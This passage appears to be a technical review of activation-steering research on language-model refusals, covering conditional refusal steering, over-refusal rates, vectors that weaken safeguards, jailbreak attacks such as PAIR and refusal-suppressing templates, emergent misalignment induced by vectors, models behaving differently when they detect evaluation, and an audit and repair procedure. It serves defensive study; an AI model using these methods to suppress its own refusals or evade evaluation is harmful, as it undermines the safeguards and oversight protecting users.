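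The software runs the check once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds the refusal vector for every token of the answer. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and whether steering starts above or below that threshold. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of each group that the models refused.

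| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always on | Harmful: conditional | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always on | Harmless: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46% | 100% | 91% | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46% | 77% | 70% | 1% | 46% | 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 53% | 93% | 86% | 5% | 90% | 6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 36% | 99% | 88% | 0% | 95% | 7% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19% | 98% | 83% | 1% | 92% | 2% |
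| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26% | 99% | 83% | 2% | 99% | 3% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81% | 84% | 87% | 3% | 81% | 3% |

The condition removed nearly all false refusals and kept most of the gain in safety. The gain was smallest on the largest model, which already refused most harmful prompts. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones, so the test doesn't show how the condition handles harmless requests that sound dangerous or harmful requests that an attacker has disguised.

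A provider can also combine conditions, for example to refuse requests that involve hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a chosen subject, which suits an assistant that should discuss only health. This reversal worked better when the chosen subject differed clearly from the others. Rules that removed refusals for some subjects sometimes interfered with rules that added them for others.

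This flexibility also creates a risk of misconfiguration. If someone accidentally reverses the comparison in the safety rule, the model refuses harmless requests and handles harmful ones without the added protection. If they reverse the sign of the refusal vector instead, the model stops refusing requests on the subjects the provider had targeted.

### Choosing the sign for each request

A model with strong safety training often refuses too much. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) steers the model on every request, adding the refusal vector when the request looks harmful and subtracting it when the request looks harmless.

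To tell them apart, the software appends a willing opening such as "Sure" to the request and records how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the addition. It compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests, using cosine similarity averaged over several layers:

similarity below the threshold: h' = h − αv

similarity at or above the threshold: h' = h + αv

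Cao and colleagues built the vectors from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. On four Llama 2 and Vicuna models, the average false refusal rate fell from 32.5% to 7.8% on XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words, and from 28% to 2% on OKTest, a similar set. Refusals of XSTest's unsafe questions also fell, from 96% to 93%, while refusals on another harmful set rose from 92% to 98%. Generation slowed by about 2%.

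The loss of general ability varied by model. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 47% to 40.5% for Llama 2 7B but by less than one percentage point for each 13-billion-parameter model. Llama 2 7B also still refused 60% of a more difficult set of harmless questions, down from 91%.

The tuning makes these results somewhat optimistic. For Vicuna 7B, the researchers used a strength of 3.5 on some test sets and 1.5 on others, but a provider has to choose one strength before knowing what users will ask.

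Missing a harmful request also does more damage in SCANS than in conditional activation steering, where the model handles the request as it would have without steering. SCANS instead subtracts the refusal vector, which makes the model more likely to comply. An attacker who can disguise a harmful request from the classifier could therefore turn the safeguard into a jailbreak with only a prompt. The harmful test sets contained direct requests, so they don't show how easy this would be.

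### Separate vectors for separate harms

Some products need to block one subject without blocking related ones. A character in a crime game, for example, has to talk about crime but shouldn't produce hate speech. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) built a separate vector for each category of harm by subtracting the average activation on unsafe text from the average on safe text. Each vector points towards a safe answer on the same topic and is meant to redirect the conversation without an outright refusal.

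The method does not check whether a request needs steering while the model runs. The provider chooses the category and strength in advance, and the software adds the vector at every token. This avoids classification errors, but it steers harmless requests as strongly as harmful ones.

The results depended heavily on the safe examples. When the researchers used harmless questions matched to each category, the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B fell from between 80% and 92.5% to zero in all three categories, but coherence fell from between 2.5 and 3.0 to between 1.4 and 2.0 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. When they used general harmless instructions instead, unsafe answers still fell to zero, and coherence stayed at 2.5 or higher. Llama 2 7B was harder to steer. Even with the general instructions, 60% of its answers about adult content remained unsafe, down from 70%.

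These are the best results across several layers and settings, so a provider should expect somewhat weaker results from a setting fixed in advance. Ghosh and colleagues say the method isn't good enough to be the only safety filter.

### Adjusting the strength for each token

The methods above choose a vector or a sign for a whole request, though only part of an answer may need steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the on-off decision with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the software computes for every token at every steered layer:

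h' = (1 − gate) × h + gate × steered h

A small classifier estimates how closely the activation resembles unwanted text, and its output, the gate, scales the change that steering makes. If a value in the activation is 1.0 and steering would change it to 2.0, a gate of 0.1 gives 1.1 and a gate of 0.9 gives 1.9. The researchers trained one classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. Because it only scales an existing intervention, the gate works with many kinds of steering.

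They tested it on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. To compare the methods fairly, they chose each one's strength to minimise toxicity while limiting the loss of fluency and knowledge. Each cell shows the toxicity score, then MMLU accuracy.

| Control | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5%; 61% | 18.5%; 53% | 29.4%; 74% |
| Plain steering vector | 13.7%; 60% | 4.5%; 52% | 14.2%; 73% |
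| Plain vector with the gate | 8.6%; 60% | 3.5%; 52% | 9.8%; 73% |
| Conditional activation steering | 11.5%; 59% | 14.1%; 53% | 11.1%; 74% |

The gate reduced toxicity on all three models with almost no overhead. It outperformed conditional activation steering by a large margin on Gemma but only a small one on the larger Qwen model, where conditional steering also preserved slightly more knowledge. The models are small, and toxic wording is a narrower problem than dangerous instructions, so the results don't show how well the gate would resist jailbreaks.

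If the classifier can't tell unwanted text from other text, its output stays near 0.5 and the software steers everything at about half strength. A provider can avoid this by switching steering off at layers where the classifier performs poorly.

The gate also works in image models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied it to DMD2, a diffusion model that generates an image in a single step. Negative guidance is difficult to add to such models, but steering doesn't need a separate negative prediction. To avoid producing offensive images, the researchers chose harmless stand-ins, such as bananas and elephants, and steered the model to blur any image containing the chosen object. Ordinary steering blurred every image to a similar degree. With the gate, the model mainly blurred images of the object, although the blur usually covered the whole picture.

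This is evidence that an image model can apply steering selectively. But each test used only 16 prompts with the object and 16 without it, and none involved unsafe content or hostile prompts, so the tests don't yet show that the method works as a safety filter.

### Is a prompt good enough?

A system prompt needs no access to activations, so it is the natural baseline. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 2B and 9B express a wide range of concepts, and found that prompting beat every steering method it tested. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by a network trained to break activations into a few interpretable parts. With better-chosen features, steering came close to the benchmark's fine-tuned reference, though neither comparison was about safety.

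The evidence on refusals is mixed. In the earlier tests of guided decoding, a safe system prompt alone made Mistral 7B refuse about as many harmful requests as conditional activation steering did in comparable models, though the two methods were measured on different tests. But the prompt sharply reduced another model's knowledge score.

Prompts did worse than steering at reducing false refusals. On XSTest, a prompt that Cao and colleagues tested for this purpose cut false refusals by Llama 2 7B from 58% to 36%, while SCANS cut them to 9%. On Llama 3 8B, the same prompt raised them from 14% to 46%. Lee and colleagues also found that conditional steering usually confined a model to one subject better than a prompt did. These prompts were the researchers' own baselines, and a more carefully written one might have done better. A provider should try several prompts first and adopt steering only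 if it improves on the best of them.

### Larger models and laboratory use

Most safety tests of steering used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. On Qwen 1.5 32B, SCANS reduced false refusals on OKTest from 39% to 17%, a smaller improvement than on the smaller models. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but a selective safeguard requires more than a direction that can change refusals.

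The best recent evidence at that scale comes from a different kind of vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that runs from role-played characters to a model's default assistant persona. In long conversations, a model can drift away from that persona and start to reinforce delusions or encourage suicide. Activation capping limits this drift by moving an activation back to the edge of its normal range along the axis if it leaves that range, and otherwise leaving it unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which capping kept Llama 3.3 70B from drifting into encouraging suicide in a conversation with a simulated user in distress.

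According to Blockchain News, capping roughly halved the rate of harmful responses and preserved performance on capability tests. Capping is useful to providers because it leaves ordinary conversations unsteered, as conditional steering does, but needs no classifier for harmful requests.

Laboratories also use steering to test their models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising an evaluation, the misalignment score rose to 8%. The original score was probably too favourable, because the model could detect that it was being tested.

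A vector's name doesn't always show whether it will make a model more or less safe. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. A provider that amplified "calm" or "joy" as a safety measure without testing it could make the model less safe. Both examples come from evaluations and don't show that Anthropic uses these vectors as safeguards in its products.

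### Setting the layer, strength and condition

Each setting can fail in two ways, and the resulting errors look different to users.

| Choice | Error in one direction | Error in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Too early: the text becomes nonsense | Too late: steering changes refusals less reliably |
| Strength of an added refusal vector | Too low: the model still answers harmful requests | Too high: false refusals, then repetitive text |
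| Condition | Too narrow: harmful requests escape steering | Too broad: the model refuses harmless requests |

Choosing the wrong layers to steer is usually the easiest mistake to notice. When Cao and colleagues steered the early layers of Llama 2 7B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8 to 2,946. Steering the middle layers raised it only to 9. Steering late layers harmed fluency even less, but Vicuna 7B then refused only 93% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 97% without steering and 99% when the middle layers were steered. The middle third of the layers is a reasonable place to start a search.

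With SCANS, results on Llama 2 7B changed little between steering strengths of 2.5 and 4, but a strength of 10 produced repetitive text. These values can't be carried over to another vector. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 on Gemma and 2.5 on Llama because their vectors all had the same length, but the two models' activations differ in scale.

The condition needs the most careful tuning. The table shows how the threshold in SCANS affected Llama 2 7B on XSTest. Lowering the threshold makes the software treat more requests as harmful.

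| Threshold | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 93.5% |
| 0.70 | 33% | 99.5% |
| 0.65 | 46% | 99.5% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 100% |

Moving the threshold from 0.75 by 0.05 in either direction more than tripled one of the two errors. At 0.60, the model refused more harmless questions than it had without steering. The right threshold also varies between models. Lee and colleagues found useful values between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so a provider has to search for a threshold again whenever it changes the model.

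The automated search by Lee and colleagues gives the two kinds of error similar weight, which may not suit every provider. A provider could accept more false refusals in a chatbot for children than in a medical reference tool, where refusing a legitimate question might be a more serious error. The provider should decide how many false refusals it will accept, tune the threshold on both difficult and everyday harmless requests, and measure the result on prompts not used for tuning.

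Testing should also cover behaviours the vector was not meant to change, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found widespread side effects across 67 behaviours in three open models.

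## Checking whether a useful steering vector weakens refusals

Providers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making answers more helpful or keeping them in a fixed format. In this setting the provider controls the vector, and an attacker can only send prompts. The vector can still make attacks easier, because steering a model towards one behaviour can also weaken its refusals.

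### Vectors for compliance and JSON output

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might use. The compliance vector is meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests. The JSON vector makes a model answer in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. They tested both on three open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

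The researchers built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, the way Lee and colleagues built their refusal vector, but reversed its sign. The software added it at nine layers on every request.

For the JSON vector, they ran 400 questions with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, subtracted one average activation from the other, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The strength of this vector adjusts itself:

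strength = average position of the JSON requests along the vector − current position along the vector

If the JSON requests average 3.0 and the current activation is at 1.0, the software adds the vector with a strength of 2.0. Neither vector's examples included a harmful request.

The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of each vector. The last three columns give the attack success rate on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used test set, sent exactly as written.

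| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance vector | Valid JSON, before and after JSON vector | Attack success: no steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% | 0% | 11.5% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% | 2% | 20% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% | 3% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The trade-off was worst for Llama 3 8B. The compliance vector removed two refusals on a test of 100 harmless requests, but it raised the number of harmful answers from 8 to 154 on the 400 harmful requests.

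A reversed refusal vector was likely to weaken refusals, and the tuning may have weakened them further. The researchers looked for a strength that gave a low refusal rate on 100 harmful questions as well as good answers to harmless ones. A provider that tuned only on harmless requests might have chosen a weaker setting. The JSON results are better evidence of a hidden side effect, because that vector concerns only the format of the answer and a formula sets its strength.

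How much a vector weakens refusals also depends on the test. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the JSON vector lowered Llama 2 7B's refusal rate from 85% to 75%, while the compliance vector lowered it to 79%. On HarmBench, the compliance vector had the larger effect.

### Attacks that adapt to the steered model

The HarmBench requests were not worded to get past the model's safety training, so Xiong and colleagues also ran automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request based on the model's answers. These attacks use only prompts and outputs. Composition-of-Principles, the attack they tested most widely, had the following success rates on the same 400 requests.

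| Model | Attack alone | With JSON vector | With compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 79.5% | 81% |
| Gemma 7B | 71% | 90% | 93.5% |

The attack already worked most of the time, so steering had limited room to improve it. But on Llama 2 7B, the compliance vector cut the attack's failure rate from 23% to 6%. The paper's text mentions success rates of nearly 99%, but the highest in its charts is 94%.

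Two other attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often against Llama 2 7B when it was steered. The compliance vector raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 20% and TAP's from 20% to 34%. The JSON vector raised the rates to 14% and 26%. These tests used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's effect is two extra successes for PAIR and three for TAP, which could be chance.

In its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. The abstract also softens the February preprint's conclusion that harmless steering "systematically erodes" the safety margin to "can erode". The milder wording fits the wider evidence, because some vectors make a model harder to attack.

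### Traits that raise or lower attack success

Li and colleagues tested vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and openness, on six models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple published templates. One template adds an instruction to begin with a sentence agreeing to help, and the other adds an instruction not to use the usual language of refusal.

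On plain requests, steering typically moved the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points in either direction. With the templates, the largest shifts were +57 and −50 points. The average absolute shift across all vectors and strengths was between 1.5 and 4 points on plain requests, depending on the model. With the willing-sentence template, it was 1.4 points for the smallest Qwen model, 13 for the 7B and 32B models, and 21 for the 14B model.

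A provider that tests a steering vector only on plain requests can miss weakened refusals. Qwen 14B refused a plain request for help with counterfeit money both with and without a sycophancy vector. With the same request in the willing-sentence template, the unsteered model still refused, but the steered model gave instructions.

A trait's name is a poor guide to whether steering towards it makes attacks more successful. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally did, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems, which sounds worrying, made attacks less successful. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) found that steering Qwen 2.5 7B towards corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised attack success on 320 direct requests from 28.7% to 45%, even though corrigibility sounds like a safety feature. Li and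 Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, also measured higher average attack success on steered versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Tests of general ability also revealed little about weakened refusals. When Li and colleagues checked three of their vectors, scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, did not change for any Qwen model. The largest change on the MMLU knowledge test was a gain of 12 points.

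### Similarity to the refusal direction

The same audit offers a way to predict which vectors are dangerous. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast attack success rose with the steering strength:

slope = (attack success at α = 1.5 − attack success at α = −1.5) / 3

If the rate is 40% at the positive setting and 10% at the negative one, the slope is 10 points per unit of α. They then compared the slopes with the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction. A negative similarity means the vector points partly away from refusal.

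With the willing-sentence template, similarity explained between 85% and 91% of the variation in slope for five of the six models. Attacks became more successful with vectors that pointed away from refusal and less successful with those that pointed towards it. The relationship was steepest in the largest model, Qwen 32B, where a 0.1 drop in similarity went with a slope about 19 points higher, compared with about 4 points for Llama 2 7B.

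Qwen 3B was the exception. Similarity explained only 2% of its variation with the willing-sentence template, compared with 66% on plain requests and 88% with the other template. Steering produced an average shift of only 1.4 points on that model with the willing-sentence template, so there was hardly any variation to explain. The exception is probably weak evidence about small models in general.

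Each regression has only nine points, one per vector, and the fit was looser in some other conditions, such as Qwen 14B on plain requests, where similarity explained 61% of the variance. Removing the refusal component from a vector reduces but does not eliminate its effect on attacks. Similarity is therefore a useful warning sign, but a vector with a similarity near zero can still weaken refusals.

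The same similarity also predicts false refusals, in which the model refuses harmless requests from ordinary users. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights pointed towards the refusal direction and made attacks less successful, but it sharply increased false refusals. A vector for self-awareness pointed the other way and reduced them. In a product test, this reduction may look like an improvement, even though the vector has made the model less likely to refuse any request, including harmful ones.

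### Early tokens and geometry

Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to changes at the start of an answer. Safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, where the model begins either to refuse, with a word like "Sorry", or to comply, with a word like "Sure". Later tokens tend to continue in the same direction. The researchers compared the token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models along harmful answers that another model had written to 125 harmful requests. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then shrank quickly.

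Li and colleagues explain the loss by geometry instead: a vector that points away from the refusal direction moves every activation away from refusal. A simplified model connects the two accounts. Let w be a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and let ⟨w,h⟩ be the harmfulness score of an activation h, found by multiplying the matching numbers in w and h and adding up the results. The model refuses when the score is above a threshold. Steering changes the score to

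new score = ⟨w,h⟩ + α⟨w,v⟩

Suppose a harmful request scores 1.2, the threshold is 0.5, and ⟨w,v⟩ is −0.4. With α = 2, the new score is

1.2 + 2 × (−0.4) = 0.4

The request is now below the threshold, so the model answers it.

The example also shows how a vector can pass a test on direct requests. Suppose an attacker disguises the request well enough to lower its score from 1.2 to 0.7.

| Request | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
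|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.2, refused | 0.8, refused | 0.4, answered |
| Disguised | 0.7, refused | 0.3, answered | −0.1, answered |

At α = 1, the model answers the direct request only when the request is disguised and the vector is applied, as in the counterfeit-money case.

Geometry thus explains the drop in the score, which changes the text through the early tokens. A lower score makes an opening such as "Sorry" less likely, and the rest of the answer follows from whichever opening the model samples. Even a modest change helps an attacker who can retry. If the chance of a compliant opening rises from 5% to 20%, the chance of getting at least one in ten independent attempts rises from 40% to 89%.

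The accounts overlap only partly. A JSON answer begins with a bracket or a code marker instead of an apology, regardless of how the model represents the request internally. A format vector could therefore suppress refusals even if it had little similarity to the refusal direction. Xiong and colleagues also report some movement in the activations. In a two-dimensional map of them, 61% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under the compliance vector and 58% under the JSON vector. Such maps distort distances, so the percentages illustrate the shift more than they measure it. Real models also have several refusal directions and no single sharp threshold.

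### Steering against over-refusal

Some providers steer models to reduce false refusals, as the SCANS method does. Because the vector is meant to change refusal behavior, the provider has strong reason to check that the model still refuses harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that the usual check misses most of the damage.

They call an intervention specific if it changes only what it is supposed to change, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

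- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, stay the same.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. Here, the model still has to refuse harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives a change in the kind of input, such as a jailbreak.

The researchers applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave every method examples of harmful requests the model should keep refusing, and chose each steering strength to improve responses to harmless requests while preserving refusals of harmful ones. To test robustness, they combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts from the internet with each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 attacks.

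The table shows their results, converted to attack success rates, for partial orthogonalisation, the method designed to leave genuine refusals alone. It builds a direction for false refusals, subtracts the part that lies along the direction for genuine refusals, and removes the remainder from the model's activations. The first column covers harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Direct attack success | Jailbreak success |
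|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 3% → 6% | 45% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 12% → 7% | 40% → 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 5% → 4% | 8% → 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 8% → 4% | 40% → 50% |

Three of the four models became slightly safer on direct requests, but jailbreak success rose by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one method cut Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score from 62% to 33%.

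Goyal and Daumé examined the activations to find the cause. Harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer requests in the harmless region therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised attacks, which are the requests at 0.7 in the threshold example. Goyal and Daumé note that a provider could add jailbreaks to the examples used for tuning, but that this may not help against new attacks.

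This result casts doubt on the safety evidence for SCANS, which comes only from direct requests.

### Vectors from a fine-tuned model

A vector can also carry over problems from the data used to make it. Emergent misalignment is a failure in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause this failure in a model without changing its weights.

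Researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code and measured the average difference between its activations and the original model's on the same coding requests. They then added this difference to the original model's activations. On two sets of harmful requests, the share of Qwen 3.5 27B's answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from zero to 23% and 35%. The fine-tuned model reached 20% and 29%. The rate also rose on the five other models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

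A vector made in the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers on either set, so steering at this strength was not enough on its own to cause them. The fine-tuned model that vector came from gave harmful answers at rates of 10% and 15%, so testing a fine-tuned model does not show whether its vector is safe.

In the main experiments, the software applied the steering vector only while the model processed the prompt and during the first three generation steps. That was enough to change whole answers, which supports the early-token explanation.

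The term "emergent misalignment" is somewhat broader than what the experiment measured. Earlier work on fine-tuning found models that gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions while still refusing many harmful requests. Cao, Lou and colleagues tested with harmful requests, so much of what they measured is weakened refusal. They also derived their vectors from deliberately flawed data. The practical risk is to a provider that extracts a "coding" or "medical advice" vector from a fine-tuned model without knowing how good the training examples were.

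The study's results also depended sharply on the settings. In one series on Qwen 3.5 27B, the rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a steering strength of 1, 9% at 2, 37% at 2.5 and 13% at 3. At 5 it was zero, because only 4 of the 313 answers were still coherent. Moving the four steered layers by one position changed the rate from 14% to 34%. The setting that gave 34% had given 23% in the main experiment on the same requests, so differences of about 10 percentage points between settings may not mean much.

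### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from small and fairly old open models. Xiong and colleagues used models released in 2023 and 2024, and Goyal and Daumé tested no model above 8 billion parameters because they lacked computing power. The largest model in any of the studies has 32 billion parameters. The Qwen 3.5 models are the most recent, but the vectors tested on them were made from bad data and weren't meant to be useful. None of the studies tested a leading hosted model, or a complete service with filters on its inputs and outputs.

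Newer models may have safety training that reaches beyond the first few tokens, which would make it harder for steering to get them to answer harmful requests. Larger models are not necessarily more robust to steering. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the larger Qwen models refused more attacks than the smaller ones without steering, but steering reduced their refusals more. That trend comes from a single model family.

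The studies also applied their vectors to every request. Applying a vector only when a user asks for JSON, for example, would put refusals at risk on fewer requests, but an attacker could ask for JSON too.

### An audit procedure

Because of these gaps, a provider cannot rely on published results for its own model and vector. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a vector as a patch to the model's behaviour and testing it before release, even if it came from harmless data. The provider first settles on the model version, vector, layers, strength, tokens to be steered and system prompt. It then runs each of the following tests with and without steering, changing nothing else.

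| Test | Requests | Warning sign with steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Harmful requests as written, from at least two test sets | More harmful answers |
| Fixed jailbreaks | The same requests inside published jailbreak prompts | A rise that the direct requests don't show |
| Adaptive attacks | Requests that an automated attack rewrites for each configuration | More successes, or successes after fewer attempts |
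| Harmless | Everyday requests and ones that sound alarming | More false refusals, or nonsense |
| Intended use | The task that the vector is meant to improve | A gain too small to justify the risk |

Evaluators have to run the adaptive attacks from scratch against the steered model, with the same number of attempts as against the unsteered one. Reusing prompts found on the unsteered model tests only whether old attacks carry over, whereas a real attacker would target the steered model from the start.

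Before running the full audit, the provider can compute the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction at the steered layer. This takes seconds once the refusal direction is known, and a clearly negative value is a reason to rebuild the vector before auditing it. A value near zero doesn't show that the vector leaves refusals intact, for the same reasons that apply to format vectors.

A random vector of the same length is another useful comparison. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) reports that even steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. If the useful vector weakens refusals no more than random ones do, the cause is probably the steering strength, and reducing it may solve the problem. If the useful vector weakens them much more, the cause is its direction.

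The number of requests determines how small a loss the audit can detect. If attack success rises from 2% to 5%, that is three extra harmful answers among 100 requests, which could easily be chance. Among 400 requests it is twelve, which is less likely to be chance. Since both configurations receive the same requests, the provider can also list those that changed from refused to answered and those that changed the other way. The average may stay stable even if many requests change in both directions, and the losses may all be in one category of harm.

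Incoherent answers should be counted separately, because studies treat them differently. Li and colleagues excluded them when calculating attack success, while Cao, Lou and colleagues kept them in the total as harmless answers. An audit should also test steering strengths slightly below and above the planned one, because a setting that is safe only within a narrow range could fail after a small change elsewhere.

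Most of this testing needs only a modest amount of computing time. With 400 direct requests, 2,500 fixed jailbreaks and 500 harmless requests, each configuration needs 3,400 answers, so testing the unsteered model and three steering strengths takes 13,600. At 8.6 seconds per answer, the speed Si and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B, the run would take about 32 hours on one graphics card, and less if the software handles several requests at once. Adaptive attacks take longer per request because each involves many attempts, so a provider may have to use a smaller sample for them. Fifty requests, as in the PAIR and TAP tests, are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

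The provider should decide before the audit how large a rise in attack success it will accept. It should also compare the vector with a plain instruction that serves the same purpose. Llama 3 8B produced valid JSON 63% of the time without the vector and 69% with it. If a better-worded prompt would achieve the same gain, the provider has little reason to accept a vector that leads to ten times as many harmful answers to direct requests.

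The whole audit needs to be repeated whenever the vector, the layers, the strength or the model changes. In the emergent-misalignment study, shifting the steering by one layer more than doubled the rate of harmful answers, and increasing the strength from 2 to 2.5 quadrupled it. After a model update, the old vector may point in a different direction relative to refusal in the new weights.

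## Repairing a steering vector that weakens refusals

When an audit shows that a useful vector weakens refusals, the provider can lower its strength, replace it with a prompt or repair it. A repair changes the vector once, before release, so that it keeps its intended effect but interferes less with refusals. The repair doesn't slow generation, because the software still adds one vector of the same size.

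### Projecting out the refusal direction

The simplest repair subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:

repaired v = v − (v · r) r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1, and v · r measures how far v extends along it. Suppose v is (−0.4, 0.9) and r is (1, 0). The first number in v is then its push on refusal, and the second is everything else, including the wanted trait. Since v · r is −0.4, the repaired vector is

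(−0.4, 0.9) − (−0.4) × (1, 0) = (0, 0.9)

The vector no longer pushes the model away from refusing, but its length has fallen from 0.985 to 0.9. Rescaling it to the old length gives (0, 0.985).

Arditi and colleagues used a similar subtraction to stop models from refusing, but they removed the refusal direction from the models' activations. Here the provider removes it only from the steering vector, which leaves the model's tendency to refuse in place.

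Li and colleagues applied the projection, without rescaling, to the vectors in their audit. For each model, they averaged the absolute change in attack success from steering across all nine traits and every strength. Projection cut this average by 15% to 25% on five of the six models and by 11% on the smallest. On Qwen 14B with the willing-sentence template, for example, the average fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

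These averages count rises and falls in attack success alike, so removing a vector's protective effect also counts as an improvement. If a vector points towards refusal, projection removes that component, which can make the model easier to attack. A provider should check the sign of v · r first and project only if it is negative, unless the aim is to reduce false refusals.

The reduction is surprisingly small, given that similarity to the refusal direction explained most of the differences between vectors in the same audit and projection sets that similarity to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector can still interfere with the others, and that later layers can turn what remains of the vector into something that affects refusal. Vectors that point away from the averaged refusal direction probably point away from related ones too, which would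 explain why similarity is a good predictor even though removing one direction leaves most of the effect.

### Learning which direction to remove

Constrained ablation, which Li and Kasneci introduced in August 2026, keeps the projection formula but learns the direction to remove. (They abbreviate it as CAST, which is also the acronym for conditional activation steering.) It starts from a random direction and searches for one whose removal makes the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered model.

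A judge that labels answers as refused or harmful can't guide this search, because its verdict doesn't show which small change to the direction would help. Li and Kasneci instead compared the probabilities of 10 to 17 tokens that are common in each model's refusals, such as "cannot":

safety loss = sum over refusal tokens of p × log(p / q)

The loss is the average of p × log(p/q) over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answers to harmful requests, where p is a token's probability in the unsteered model and q is its probability with the repaired vector. If "cannot" has a p of 0.6 and a q of 0.3, its term is 0.6 × log 2 = 0.42. If q is 0.8 instead, the term is −0.17. The search therefore favours vectors that make the model refuse more than it did without steering.

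Minimising this loss alone could produce a vector that makes the model refuse almost everything, so the search has two constraints. The first limits how much the steering effect weakens by requiring the repaired vector to keep token probabilities close to those under the original vector on prompts that bring out the trait. The second is that, on harmless requests that sound alarming, refusal tokens must not become more likely overall than in the unsteered model.

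The software combines the safety loss and the two limits into one total:

total = safety loss + λ₁ × (effect loss − effect limit) + λ₂ × (false-refusal loss − false-refusal limit)

It then alternates between two kinds of update, which is why the method is called primal-dual. The primal update changes the direction to reduce the total. The dual update changes each weight λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (loss − limit))

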